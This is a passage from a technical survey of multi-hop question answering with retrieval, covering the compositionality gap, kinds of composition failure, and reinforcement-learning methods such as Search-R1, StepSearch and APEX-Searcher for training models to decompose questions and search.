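| GLM-4-Plus | Sub-answers | 51.7 | 67.4 | 55.4 |
| GLM-4-Plus | Retrieved text | 49.4 | 70.6 | 64.2 |

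On HotpotQA, all three models scored higher when they answered from the retrieved text than from the sub-answers, by 4 to 9 points of F1 and 4 to 8 points of exact match. On the other two datasets, the better input depended on the model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini does better with sub-answers because it is good at reasoning, while the other two models handle long text better. That explanation fits Qwen2.5-72B but not GLM-4-Plus, which did better with sub-answers on MuSiQue. Some of the gaps are also too small to need an explanation. For GPT-4o-mini on MuSiQue, F1 is higher with the sub-answers, but exact match is higher with the retrieved text, at 38.5 versus 37.0.

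ChainRAG can produce its final answer from either the sub-answers or the retrieved text. Zhu and colleagues' tests of its parts, all with GPT-4o-mini, suggest that each method depends on the quality of its input. Removing the step that fills in missing names made the sub-questions worse. The sub-answer method then lost 2.9 points of F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 5.5 on HotpotQA, while the retrieved-text method lost only 0.2 and 3.0. Replacing the linked sentences with ordinary chunks of text hurt the retrieved-text method more. On MuSiQue, it lost 7.7 points, compared with 2.6 for the sub-answer method.

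Answering from the retrieved text works better on HotpotQA, possibly because people wrote its questions freely and splitting them can lose some of the wording. A model that reads the original question alongside the evidence still has that wording. Zhu and colleagues did not test a final step that gives the model both the sub-answers and the text.

### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap in 2022, in the same work as Self-Ask. To calculate it, suppose a model answers 100 two-hop questions, and also answers the two sub-questions of each one separately:

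| | Whole question right | Whole question wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sub-answers right | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| At least one sub-answer wrong | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The model answered both sub-questions correctly for 60 questions but gave the wrong final answer to 24 of them, so the compositionality gap is 24/60, or 40%. Those 24 failures are also 24% of all the questions and 48% of the wrong answers. Published figures for composition failures use different denominators, so their percentages may not be comparable.

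Khandelwal and Pavlick (*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, 2025) repeated the measurement on newer models. They gave each model ten examples of a task, showing only the input and output, and then a new input. In one task, the model must give the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". The others go from a park to its country's capital, from a book to its author's birth year, and from a number to the result of adding 100 and doubling. The table shows the gap across 100 examples of each task, as a share of those where the model got every hop right.

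| Model | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini | 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but the improvement diminished with size. The gap was no smaller for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters than for the 70-billion-parameter version. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, and both did better than DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from the same companies and answered directly. OpenAI has not published how o4-mini works, so some of its lead may have another cause.

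The bare format probably makes the gap look somewhat larger than it would be for ordinary questions, because a model has to infer the task from the examples and may fail at that even when it could have joined the two facts. The models are also at least a year old. But newer tests with full questions show that models still have this problem when they answer without writing anything first.

### Composing silently

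A model composes silently when it joins two facts inside the network and writes only the answer. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 open models with their reasoning mode switched off. The questions, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", used chains of Wikidata facts that were one to six hops long. When a model had to answer from memory, they counted only the chains for which it knew every fact.

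Three large models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, correctly answered only 37% to 64% of two-hop questions from memory, a compositionality gap of 36% to 63%. With four or more hops, they got at most 12% right.

The result was very different when the prompt contained the facts. Detkov and colleagues gave every person and thing an invented name, so the models could not answer from memory, and added 16 decoy chains. All three models answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of three-hop questions. Accuracy fell as the number of hops increased further, and at six hops even Kimi, the best of the three, answered only 29% correctly.

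A retrieval system puts the facts in the prompt, so it mostly faces the easier of these two problems. But real evidence is messier than a list of one-line facts with a single answer at each hop. In another of Detkov and colleagues' tests, the prompt listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points. The models could almost always name one of a point's direct neighbors, but they named a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. Each point had about three neighbors, so the models had to follow several branches at once and rule out the direct neighbors.

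Smaller models can fail even on a short, clean prompt. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with up to 8 billion parameters read three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as another person, then had to give a birth year that required combining two of these facts. They had almost no trouble with single facts, but none reliably beat random guessing on the two-fact questions, where a guess would be right a third of the time. The best reached about 50%, and most of that advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. These models had only general pretraining, which probably explains part of the contrast with the three large models.

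#### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Two experiments with small models suggest why it is hard for models to combine facts from memory without writing out the intermediate steps. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models learned single facts with up to 97% accuracy but correctly answered only about 1% of questions such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?"

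Karmim and colleagues then added text that combined two facts about some of the people. The best mixture raised accuracy on new two-hop questions about those people to 76%. Accuracy for people who had never appeared in combined facts stayed at 1% to 2% with all nine versions of the text. The useful text left out the friend's name, as the test questions did, while text that always named the friend did not help by itself. The models seem to have learned combinations for particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

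Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked inside an eight-layer model trained on made-up symbols. The lower layers identified the bridge entity correctly. The upper layers then had to look up a fact about that entity, which training had never required them to do for many facts. When the model was trained on single facts, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers learned only to turn it into output. The model therefore failed whenever the second fact had appeared in training only by itself.

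Zhang and colleagues fixed this by running the same layers twice, feeding the output of the first pass into the second. Layers that can look up a fact in the first pass can then look up another in the second. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a different remedy, training a model to form intermediate "thinking states" instead of writing out steps. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way answered two-hop questions about as accurately as one that wrote a chain of thought, and did so faster.

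All of these remedies change the model itself, which the developer of a question-answering system usually can't do. The developer can instead put the facts in the prompt and have the model reason in writing, which worked well in the chemistry tests described earlier. Written reasoning fails in its own ways, but it leaves a record that a person or a program can check.

### Six ways to get the answer wrong

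The table gives one example of each common kind of composition failure. In each one, the system already has the facts it needs. The first two examples and the last come from published studies, and the other three are illustrations.

| Failure | The question and what the system has | Wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity chosen | Which field studies a certain uranium compound? One passage names uranium chemistry, and another mentions actinide chemists. | Actinide chemistry | Uranium chemistry |
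| Condition dropped | Which ligands work *alongside* certain phosphorus compounds? One passage names both groups. | Phosphines, which are phosphorus compounds | N-heterocyclic carbenes |
| Two entities merged | When was George W. Bush's mother first lady? The passages cover Barbara Bush (1989 to 1993) and Laura Bush (2001 to 2009). | Barbara Bush, from 2001 to 2009 | 1989 to 1993 |
| Wrong comparison | Which film's director was born first? The years are 1985 for *La La Land* and 1970 for *Tenet*. | *La La Land* | *Tenet* |
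| Conflicting sub-answers | Which former Pittsburgh Pirates player was nicknamed "The Cobra"? One search finds the boxer Carl Froch, and another finds Dave Parker. | Carl Froch | Dave Parker |
| Wrong order of operations | How do the 15 states with the most bridges rank nationally by average bridge age? The system has data for every state. | Ranks among the 15 | Ranks among all states |

Both chemistry examples come from Astaraki and colleagues. In the first, the wrong answer is related but too broad, because uranium is one of the actinides. A lenient grader might have accepted that answer.

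The second question concerns ligands, which are molecules that bind to a metal atom. The first search found a sentence naming both groups, but later searches kept returning text about phosphines, and the model answered with the name that had appeared most often in the results. Accuracy averaged 30.9% in runs where the search results centered on a similar but wrong substance, compared with 84.8% in other runs. Hard questions are probably more likely to produce misleading search results, so the misleading text may not account for the whole difference.

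A sub-answer can also conflict with what the model learned in training, which may be why searching turned some correct answers wrong in the chemistry tests. Astaraki and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions may make some models favor any text they are given, but they did not test this. In the "Cobra" example, the conflict can be settled from the original question, since only Dave Parker played for the Pirates. When two passages give different dates for the same event, the question doesn't help, so the system has to judge which source is more reliable or report both dates.

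The bridge example comes from *Rethinking Decomposition* (Liao, Gill and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different task, translating questions into SQL, the standard language for databases. Its system doesn't search for passages or carry names from one to the next. The question asked for the top 15 states by number of bridges, along with their ranks by average bridge age and total deck area. The system should have ranked all the states before selecting 15, but it selected first, so no state could rank lower than 15th, even if it was 40th in the country. Order matters in arithmetic too. Adding 100 to 922 and then doubling gives 2,044, but doubling 922 and then adding 100 gives 1,944.

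Human reviewers judged 96.9% of the system's 258 sub-questions valid, so bad splits caused few of the errors. Yet splitting did not significantly improve accuracy. With GPT-4o, the system produced correct results for 90 of 100 questions when it wrote each query directly, 85 when it split only the questions it judged complex, and 86 when it split most of them. With a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, splitting most questions fixed five errors and introduced six.

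Direct generation already worked well here because the model had a description of the relevant tables from the start and could express the whole question in one query. A system looking for Mack Rides' home country can't do this. Still, the result shows that good sub-questions do not guarantee a good final answer.

### How often composition fails

Astaraki and colleagues report that, on average across eleven models, 87.3% of wrong answers in their chemistry tests were composition failures. The rate ranged from 71.8% for GPT-5 (163 of 227 wrong answers) to 95.6% for Mistral Large (280 of 293). They attribute these failures to the models' reasoning rather than their search.

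The figure depends on a broad definition of composition failure, which covers any wrong answer where the evidence for the correct one had been in the model's context at any step. But the system kept only the two best passages from each earlier search, so the evidence may have been gone by the time the model answered. The model may also have found the evidence for the last hop without finding the rest of the chain. A passage that names the right compound is little use if the model has not found the fact connecting that compound to the question.

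They therefore looked separately at cases where the system had retrieved evidence for every hop, and report a figure of 58.6% for these. The wording is ambiguous, but this is probably a share of *all* wrong answers. If it covered only wrong answers with complete retrieval, it should be close to 100%, because the final evidence would be there in every case. The figure is also not the failure rate with complete evidence, which was about 22% on questions the models could not answer from memory (accuracy was 77.9%).

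On that reading, the wrong answers fall into three groups:

- In 58.6%, the system had retrieved something for every hop.
- In another 28.7%, it had the final evidence but had missed an earlier hop.
- In the remaining 12.7%, it never found the final evidence.

About 19% of answers were wrong, so roughly 11% of questions ended in a wrong answer despite complete retrieval. Even this figure may overstate composition failure, because a hop counted as retrieved if any passage mentioned its main entity or relation. A passage can mention a compound without stating the fact the question needs.

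Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, used a stricter definition of failure and found much lower rates. They counted a failure only if the model answered both sub-questions correctly when asked them separately. They first removed every two-hop question that the models could answer without both gold documents. They then gave the remaining questions, with only those two documents, to Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters.

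By this definition, up to 18% of wrong answers were composition failures. The study is about reasoning across languages, but the 18% comes from a test with the question and both documents in Chinese. The figure was 14% when everything was in English, and 5% to 11% when at least one document was in a different language from the question.

Most of the gap between 18% and 87.3% comes from how the two studies define a composition failure and how many passages the models had to read. Astaraki and colleagues count a composition failure when a model has the right passage but misreads it, so many of the chemistry failures may be errors in reading one passage rather than in joining two facts. Meng and colleagues exclude these cases because the model would also get the sub-question wrong. The chemistry models also had to find the evidence among about 18 passages, while Gemma 3 had only the two it needed.

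Mixing languages lowered scores overall. F1 fell from 56.1 to 48.6 when only the second document was in a language other than English, but only to 55.5 when only the first document was. The second document contains the final answer, so the model may have more trouble finding or translating the answer than following the bridge entity.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Of the 50 right answers in the count of 100 questions above, 14 came with at least one wrong sub-answer. Meng and colleagues found many real cases like these. One of their questions asks about the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The actress was Shirley Temple, who became chief of protocol. A model might fail to name her when asked who played the role and still give the right position.

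Among the questions Gemma 3 answered correctly with everything in English, it failed only the first sub-question in 7% of cases. This share rose to 12% for English questions with a document in another language, and to 33% for Chinese ones. Scoring may explain part of the increase, because a model that identifies the right person gets no credit for the sub-question if it writes a foreign name differently from the reference answer.

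The researchers had removed questions that could be answered by guessing from the second document, so the model did not get these right answers that way. When they deleted parts of each document and measured the drop in the correct answer's probability, the first document accounted for at least a third of the total effect, so the model was using information about the bridge entity that it could not state when asked.

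Such answers were fragile, however. Scores on these questions fell sharply when Meng and colleagues inserted other documents on topics similar to that of the first document, and fell less when the inserted documents were unrelated. A system that gets the right answer this way on a clean test may therefore do much worse with real search results, which tend to cover similar topics.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found something similar in a small Llama 3 model. When the model gave the Spanish word for a word's opposite, they could detect the English opposite in its middle layers before the Spanish word appeared. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director. The model seems to have learned a direct link from the film to the year. Across all the tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to whether the middle step was detectable.

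In the chemistry tests, models also often answered correctly without evidence for every hop. Among questions they had got wrong from memory alone, models still answered 49.2% correctly when at least one hop had no evidence. One question led from a class of compounds through a spiral-shaped molecule to a group of metal ions. The search found nothing about the molecule, but the model still gave the correct answer, a coordination polymer.

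### What helps

When the sub-questions form a chain, the system can return the last sub-answer as the final answer, with nothing to combine. This works only if that sub-answer is correct and the last sub-question asks for exactly what the user wanted. For a comparison question, a program can compare the two dates or numbers once the system has found them. The program would not mistake the later year for the earlier one, provided the model has correctly translated "born first" into "smaller number".

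Other questions need a model to write the final answer, and it helps to give the model the original question again, along with the sub-questions and their answers. Meng and colleagues tested this with three calls, in which the model answered the first sub-question, then the second with the first answer filled in, and finally the original question with both sub-questions and their answers in the prompt. On the questions that had been composition failures, average F1 rose from 7.2 to 39.8.

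That gain looks larger than it is because the researchers had selected questions the model had just got wrong, so almost any second attempt would have raised the score. Telling the model to think step by step is a fairer comparison, and it helped less on the same questions. The three-call method also did better on the full set. But it used reference sub-questions written in advance, and a real system would have to write its own.

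The score of 39.8 is also low given that the model had already answered both parts of these questions correctly. In these chains, the second sub-answer is the answer to the whole question, so returning it unchanged should have scored much higher. This is a good reason not to add a final writing step when the question doesn't need one.

A system can also list the conditions in the original question and check the answer against each. For the ligand question, the answer has to be a class of ligands, and a passage has to show it working alongside the phosphorus compounds. Phosphines are a class of ligands, but they would fail the second condition. The conditions have to come from the original question because the sub-answers won't reflect any condition that the sub-questions left out.

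There is little evidence that such checks help at the final step. Liao and colleagues had their system check whether each sub-question and the finished query matched the user's question, but it still missed the bridge-ranking error. They did not test the system without these checks, so the checks may have caught other errors. A stronger model for the final step may help a little. When Liao and colleagues used one to redo rejected queries on a set of 30 questions, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 43.3%, or two more correct answers. On another set of 32, it made no difference.

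Requiring a passage for every claim makes a missing hop visible. In the coordination polymer example, the system would have had no passage to cite for the spiral-shaped molecule, and it could have searched again or warned the user. In the chemistry tests, answers were more accurate when retrieved passages supported more of the model's intermediate steps. Among runs that had found at least 80% of the hops, accuracy was 66.7% when passages supported fewer than 40% of the sentences in those steps, and 85.9% when they supported 60% or more. This is only a correlation. Easier questions probably lead to both better support and better answers, and Astaraki and colleagues did not compare systems with and without citations.

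A citation also can't show that the model chose the right claim. In the uranium example, the model could have cited a real passage about actinide chemists for its wrong answer.

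## Training a model to decompose and search

A prompt can tell a model to split a question and search for the parts. But language models learn by predicting text, and that training doesn't reward them for writing queries that find the right passage. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason why prompted search often falls short. Developers can train a model on examples of good searches, as *ReAct* did with 3,000 successful runs, but such examples are hard to collect in large numbers. Backpropagation, the usual way of training a network from its errors, also can't pass through a search engine, because the engine is not part of the network.

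*Reinforcement learning* avoids both problems. The model attempts a question, a program scores the result, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. This requires only questions with known answers.

### How Search-R1 works

Search-R1 uses a loop much like ReAct's. Its prompt has no worked examples of searching and never tells the model to decompose the question. It asks the model to reason between a pair of thinking tags whenever it receives new information, to put a query between search tags if it lacks some knowledge, and to put a bare answer between answer tags when it is ready. One complete attempt at a question is a *rollout*:

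1. The model writes until it closes a search query or an answer.
2. If it wrote a query, the program runs the search and inserts the top three passages between information tags.
3. If it wrote an answer, the rollout ends.
4. If it wrote neither, the program inserts a sentence saying that the action was incorrect and needs rethinking.
5. The loop repeats until the model answers or reaches a limit on actions.

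The reward is 1 if the answer is an exact match and 0 otherwise. Any splitting of the question happens in the model's thoughts and queries, and earns nothing by itself. Training aims to maximize:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x;\, R)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x; R)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x; R)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward *r* over questions *x* from the training set *D*, where *y* is a rollout that the current model *π<sub>θ</sub>* produces with the search engine *R*. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from a fixed reference model, *π*<sub>ref</sub>, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Together, the two terms train the model to answer as many questions correctly as possible while staying close to the reference model.

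A rollout mixes text by the model with text from Wikipedia, and only the first kind reflects the model's choices. Search-R1 therefore *masks* the retrieved passages, leaving them in the model's input but out of the calculation that updates it. With PPO, the paper's main training algorithm, the update for one rollout maximizes:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I_t}\sum_{t:\, I_t = 1} \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

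The mask *I<sub>t</sub>* is 1 for a token the model wrote and 0 for a retrieved one. The *advantage*, *A<sub>t</sub>*, estimates how much better the result was than expected, and *ρ<sub>t</sub>* is the token's new probability divided by its old one. Clipping limits how much the objective can increase from changing a token's probability in one update. Without the mask, a successful rollout would also teach the model to reproduce the encyclopedia text it had retrieved. When Jin and colleagues removed the mask from a 7-billion-parameter model, average exact match over seven datasets fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

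### Results against prompting

Jin and colleagues trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. They used both the *base* models, which have only learned to predict text, and the *instruct* models, which have also learned to follow instructions. The training questions came from HotpotQA and from Natural Questions, a dataset of mostly single-hop questions. All the search methods used the same dense retriever over Wikipedia. The table gives exact match on four multi-hop datasets, including Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions.

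| Method | Size | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 3B | 25.5 | 22.6 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| IRCoT | 3B | 16.4 | 17.1 | 6.7 | 24.0 |
| Search-R1, base | 3B | 28.4 | 27.3 | 4.9 | 8.8 |
| Search-R1, instruct | 3B | 32.4 | 31.9 | 10.3 | 26.4 |
| One search | 7B | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 20.8 |
| IRCoT | 7B | 13.3 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 22.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, no search | 7B | 24.2 | 27.3 | 8.3 | 29.6 |
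| Search-R1, base | 7B | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 |
| Search-R1, instruct | 7B | 37.0 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 36.8 |

At 7 billion parameters, the gains were large on every dataset, including the three that Search-R1 did not train on. Training without a search engine helped much less, so the improvement did not come only from practice at answering questions. At 3 billion parameters, the base model barely beat a single search on MuSiQue and Bamboogle.

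The IRCoT scores look too low, though. IRCoT trails a single search by almost 17 points in this table, but it slightly outscored Search-R1 on HotpotQA in the DetouR comparison, which used a different retriever. IRCoT was probably badly set up in the study behind this table, so the table overstates how much training adds to good prompting.

### Good searches that earn nothing

Rewarding only the final answer creates a *credit assignment* problem, because one number has to teach the model which of its many choices were good. Here are two invented rollouts for the Lost Gravity question:

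| Rollout | Queries | Gold passages found | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Lost Gravity manufacturer", then "Mack Rides country" | Both | The Netherlands | 0 |
| B | "Lost Gravity country" | Only the one on the ride | Germany, as a guess | 1 |

Rollout A contains exactly the searches needed to answer the question, but the model confuses the country where the ride stands with the country where it was made. In rollout B, the model never looks up Mack Rides.

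GRPO, a common alternative to PPO, makes the problem easy to see. It compares several rollouts of the same question and gives every token in a rollout the same advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If A and B are the only two rollouts, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so A's advantage is −1 and B's is +1. Training makes the query "Mack Rides country" less likely and the guess more likely. PPO can give different tokens different advantages because it uses a second network to estimate how well the rollout is going. However, that network also learns only from final rewards.

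Search-R1 works because, over thousands of questions, good searches lead to right answers more often than guesses do. But the signal is noisy, and training doesn't remove every bad search habit. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way and found that 23% of its rollouts had no search, a repeated query or an invalid one. The retrieved text contained the answer in 43% of those rollouts, compared with 64% of the rest. Part of that gap exists because a rollout with no search retrieves nothing, and hard questions probably cause more repeated queries. Well-formed queries often missed too, since two-thirds of the rollouts that failed to find the answer had none of these faults.

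### Rewarding each search

StepSearch scores every search as it happens. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, reward a search for bringing the system closer to the gold passages and penalize it for returning passages the system already has. For search *t*:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(c_i^t - m_i^t,\, 0\big) \;-\; \frac{\text{passages seen before}}{k}$$

Here *n* is the number of gold passages, *c<sub>i</sub><sup>t</sup>* is the highest similarity score between gold passage *i* and any of the *k* new results, and *m<sub>i</sub><sup>t</sup>* is the highest score for that passage from earlier searches. The score is based on shared words.

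Suppose the first search in rollout A finds the article on the ride, which scores 1 against one gold passage and 0.2 against the other. The reward is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. The second search finds the article on Mack Rides, and the gain is (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4. If one of its three results is a repeat, a penalty of 1/3 reduces the reward to about 0.07. Repeating the first search exactly would give a reward of −1. Rollout A now gets credit for its searches even though its answer is wrong.

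StepSearch also rewards queries that resemble reference queries, which GPT-4o wrote from MuSiQue's sub-questions. Wang and colleagues compared it with PPO training that rewarded only the final answer's F1. With the 7-billion-parameter base model, StepSearch raised exact match from 37.4 to 38.0 on HotpotQA, 28.2 to 38.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA, 19.8 to 21.6 on MuSiQue and 43.2 to 46.7 on Bamboogle. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 9 to 15 points. The 7-billion StepSearch model scored higher than Search-R1 on three datasets but lower on HotpotQA, at 38.0 against 43.2. Search-R1 had been trained on HotpotQA and StepSearch on MuSiQue.

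The results of removing parts of StepSearch are harder to interpret. Removing the repeat penalty lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on 2WikiMultihopQA by 8.5 points, but removing both the penalty and the reward for new information lowered it by only 2.5. Either the reward hurts performance without the penalty, or scores vary a lot between training runs.

*SubSearch* (Petcu, Kanoulas and de Rijke, 2026) uses no gold passages or reference queries. It computes two rewards from the similarity of dense vectors. The *answerability* reward measures how closely a sub-question resembles the passages it retrieves. The *decomposition* reward is higher when the sub-questions together cover the original question and differ from one another. These rewards count only when the final answer is wrong. A version with a simple weighted sum penalized correct answers reached through imperfect sub-questions,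 and it scored 26.9 on HotpotQA after 400 training steps, compared with 35.1 for the final version.

Under this rule, rollout A now earns some reward, but rollout B still earns full reward for its guess. Answerability also measures how well a sub-question matches the retrieved pages, not whether it asks about the right thing. "Which university did Peter Jackson attend?" would score well on pages about Jackson's education, even though the original question was about Tolkien.

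### A simpler explanation for the gains

With a 3-billion-parameter base model, SubSearch beat Search-R1 by 3.5 to 13.5 points on the four multi-hop datasets. But SubSearch's training also includes a small reward for using the tags correctly, and StepSearch gives no answer reward to a badly formatted rollout. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such a *format reward* on its own. The 3-billion-parameter model earned 0.2 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0.8 for a right answer in the wrong format.

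The table lists their scores with those of the other methods. All scores are exact match for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with three passages per search.

| What training rewards | Algorithm | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (Search-R1) | PPO | 28.4 | 27.3 | 4.9 | 8.8 |
| Answer only (Search-R1) | GRPO | 29.7 | 27.4 | 6.6 | 12.8 |
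| Answer, queries and each search (StepSearch) | PPO | 32.9 | 33.9 | 18.1 | 32.8 |
| Answer, sub-questions and format (SubSearch) | GRPO | 36.2 | 35.1 | 10.1 | 26.3 |
| Answer and format | PPO | 37.1 | 38.7 | 15.0 | 32.3 |
| Answer and format | GRPO | 37.2 | 38.3 | 14.8 | 30.7 |

The format reward alone beat SubSearch on all four datasets. It also beat StepSearch on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA and nearly matched it on Bamboogle. StepSearch was clearly ahead only on MuSiQue, the dataset it was trained on. The scores come from separate papers, but the models and retrieval settings are similar enough to suggest that Search-R1's small base model was mostly failing to operate the search tool. Much of the apparent improvement in searching may have come from using the tags correctly. The 7-billion-parameter base model had less trouble, and with PPO the format reward raised its average across seven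 datasets only from 43.1 to 43.4.

In a follow-up study, Jin and colleagues also tested a direct reward for retrieval. A rollout with a wrong answer received an extra 0.1 if the retrieved text contained the correct answer, which is the kind of credit rollout A lacks. Average exact match fell in three of four settings, by as much as 4.9 points, and rose by 0.3 in the fourth. They conclude that the answer reward already teaches the model to write good queries. However, their retrieval reward was crude because it checked only for the final answer, so finding the first passage in a chain earned nothing.

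Newer methods try to define a useful search more precisely. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards a search by how much its results raise the model's confidence in the correct answer, compared with random passages. This could still undervalue an early hop, because the article on Lost Gravity might make "the Netherlands" seem more likely than "Germany". *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026) instead rewards finding and citing entities that lie closer to the answer in a graph, so the model gets credit for a bridge entity before the answer appears. For much longer searches, *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) supplies key pieces of evidence as guidance during training, about five for each of more than 6,000 questions.

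### Separating searching from answering

DeSA, the method in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, also uses a retrieval reward, but only in a separate first stage of training. In that stage, the model gets a reward of 1 if any retrieved passage contains the answer, regardless of what it then writes. In the second stage, it gets 1 only if its answer is an exact match. The rationale for separating the rewards is that a model can't learn to answer from evidence it hasn't found, and that mixing them gives it conflicting training signals.

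| Training of the 3-billion instruct model | Average exact match, seven datasets |
|---|---|
| Answer reward only (Search-R1 with GRPO) | 33.6 |
| Both rewards at once | 35.0 |
| Retrieval first, then answers (DeSA) | 36.3 |

The faulty rollouts fell from 23% to 7%, and the share of questions for which the retrieved text contained the answer rose from 59.5% to 64.5%. With the 7-billion-parameter instruct model, DeSA averaged 41.8, against 39.6 for the same Search-R1 baseline. Search-R1's best result, however, is 43.1, from the base model trained with PPO.

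Separation accounts for only 1.3 points of the 2.7-point gain in the table. The timing of the switch matters because a retrieval reward is useful early in training but a poor objective to keep optimizing. After about 50 steps of the first stage, exact match dropped abruptly while retrieval kept improving, as the model had learned to collect passages at the expense of answering. When Wang and colleagues started the second stage after that drop, the model took much longer to recover.

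### Training the decomposition by itself

In *APEX-Searcher*, Chen, Kong and colleagues (2026) instead separate planning from carrying out the plan. They argue that a single final reward can punish a good plan for a bad search, or a good search for a bad plan. They train the planner by reinforcement learning because a question can have several valid decompositions. They train the part that searches and answers to imitate 14,604 examples written by larger models, because writing queries and extracting answers follow more regular patterns.

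The planner never has to search during its training. Its reward compares its sub-questions with MuSiQue's reference ones:

$$R_{\text{plan}} = \frac{2\,|M|}{|S_{\text{gen}}| + |S_{\text{gold}}|}$$

*S*<sub>gen</sub> and *S*<sub>gold</sub> are the model's sub-questions and the reference ones, and *M* is the set of matched pairs. Each sub-question can match at most one from the other set, and only if their vectors have a similarity above 0.8. If the reference for Lost Gravity has two sub-questions and the model writes those two plus an unnecessary third, the reward is 4/5. The reward discourages plans with unnecessary sub-questions, and plans got shorter during training.

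The reward ignores the order of the sub-questions, and the threshold may allow small wording changes that alter a sub-question's meaning. For example, "In which city was Chopin born?" and "In which city did Chopin grow up?" could easily count as a match. The planner also writes its list only once, whereas D²Plan can revise its plan after failed searches.

The table shows average exact match on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, calculated from Chen and colleagues' scores for the instruct models.

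| Planning | Training for search and answers | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 13.4 | 27.6 |
| Prompted | No | 12.6 | 30.4 |
| Trained | No | 18.1 | 33.8 |
| None | Yes | 23.5 | 29.1 |
| Prompted | Yes | 24.2 | 33.6 |
| Trained | Yes | 33.5 | 37.6 |

With the rest of the system trained, teaching the model to plan added 9.3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 4.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. This is good evidence that small models can learn decomposition as a separate skill.

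APEX-Searcher's advantage over other systems is less clear. At 7 billion parameters, it led the strongest baseline in the paper, StepSearch, by 3.1 points, with StepSearch averaging 34.5. All of that lead comes from 2WikiMultihopQA, where APEX-Searcher scored 54.0 and StepSearch 36.6. On MuSiQue, APEX-Searcher trailed by 16.4 to 22.6. Its imitation examples included questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, whose templates produce predictable decompositions. The paper compares APEX-Searcher with only the instruct version of Search-R1, which it beat by 5.2 points. The base version's published scores average 36.1, which would reduce the lead to 1.5 points.

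The first row of the table is also a fairer baseline for judging Search-R1's training. An untrained 7-billion-parameter model in APEX-Searcher's search loop scored 35.1 on HotpotQA and 31.3 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Search-R1's instruct model scored 37.0 and 41.4 in a similar setup. Its leads of about 2 and 10 points are far smaller than its leads over IRCoT.

### Turning sub-answers into training data

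All of these methods need correct answers to the training questions. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how a model can produce its own. It uses Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion, 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, and first trains them on single-hop questions with correct answers. The procedure for harder questions is:

1. The model follows MuSiQue's reference decomposition, answering each sub-question from the supplied passages and inserting the answer into the next.
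2. At the last step, it answers the original question with the completed last sub-question as a hint.
3. A filter drops the example if any answer is badly formed or appears in neither the passages nor the question.
4. The model trains on the original question paired with its own final answer, without the sub-questions.

Training has three rounds, which add questions with two, three and then four hops. One two-hop question is about the state where Michael Schwerner died and asks when it adopted right-to-work status. The model first answers "Mississippi" and then "1954", and 1954 becomes the label for the whole question. The comparison method labels each question with the answer the model gives without decomposing it.

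The table gives exact-match scores on MuSiQue. The middle column shows the starting model's scores without training, when it receives the reference sub-questions at test time.

| Model | Hops | Starting model, direct answer | Starting model with sub-questions | After three rounds, direct answer |
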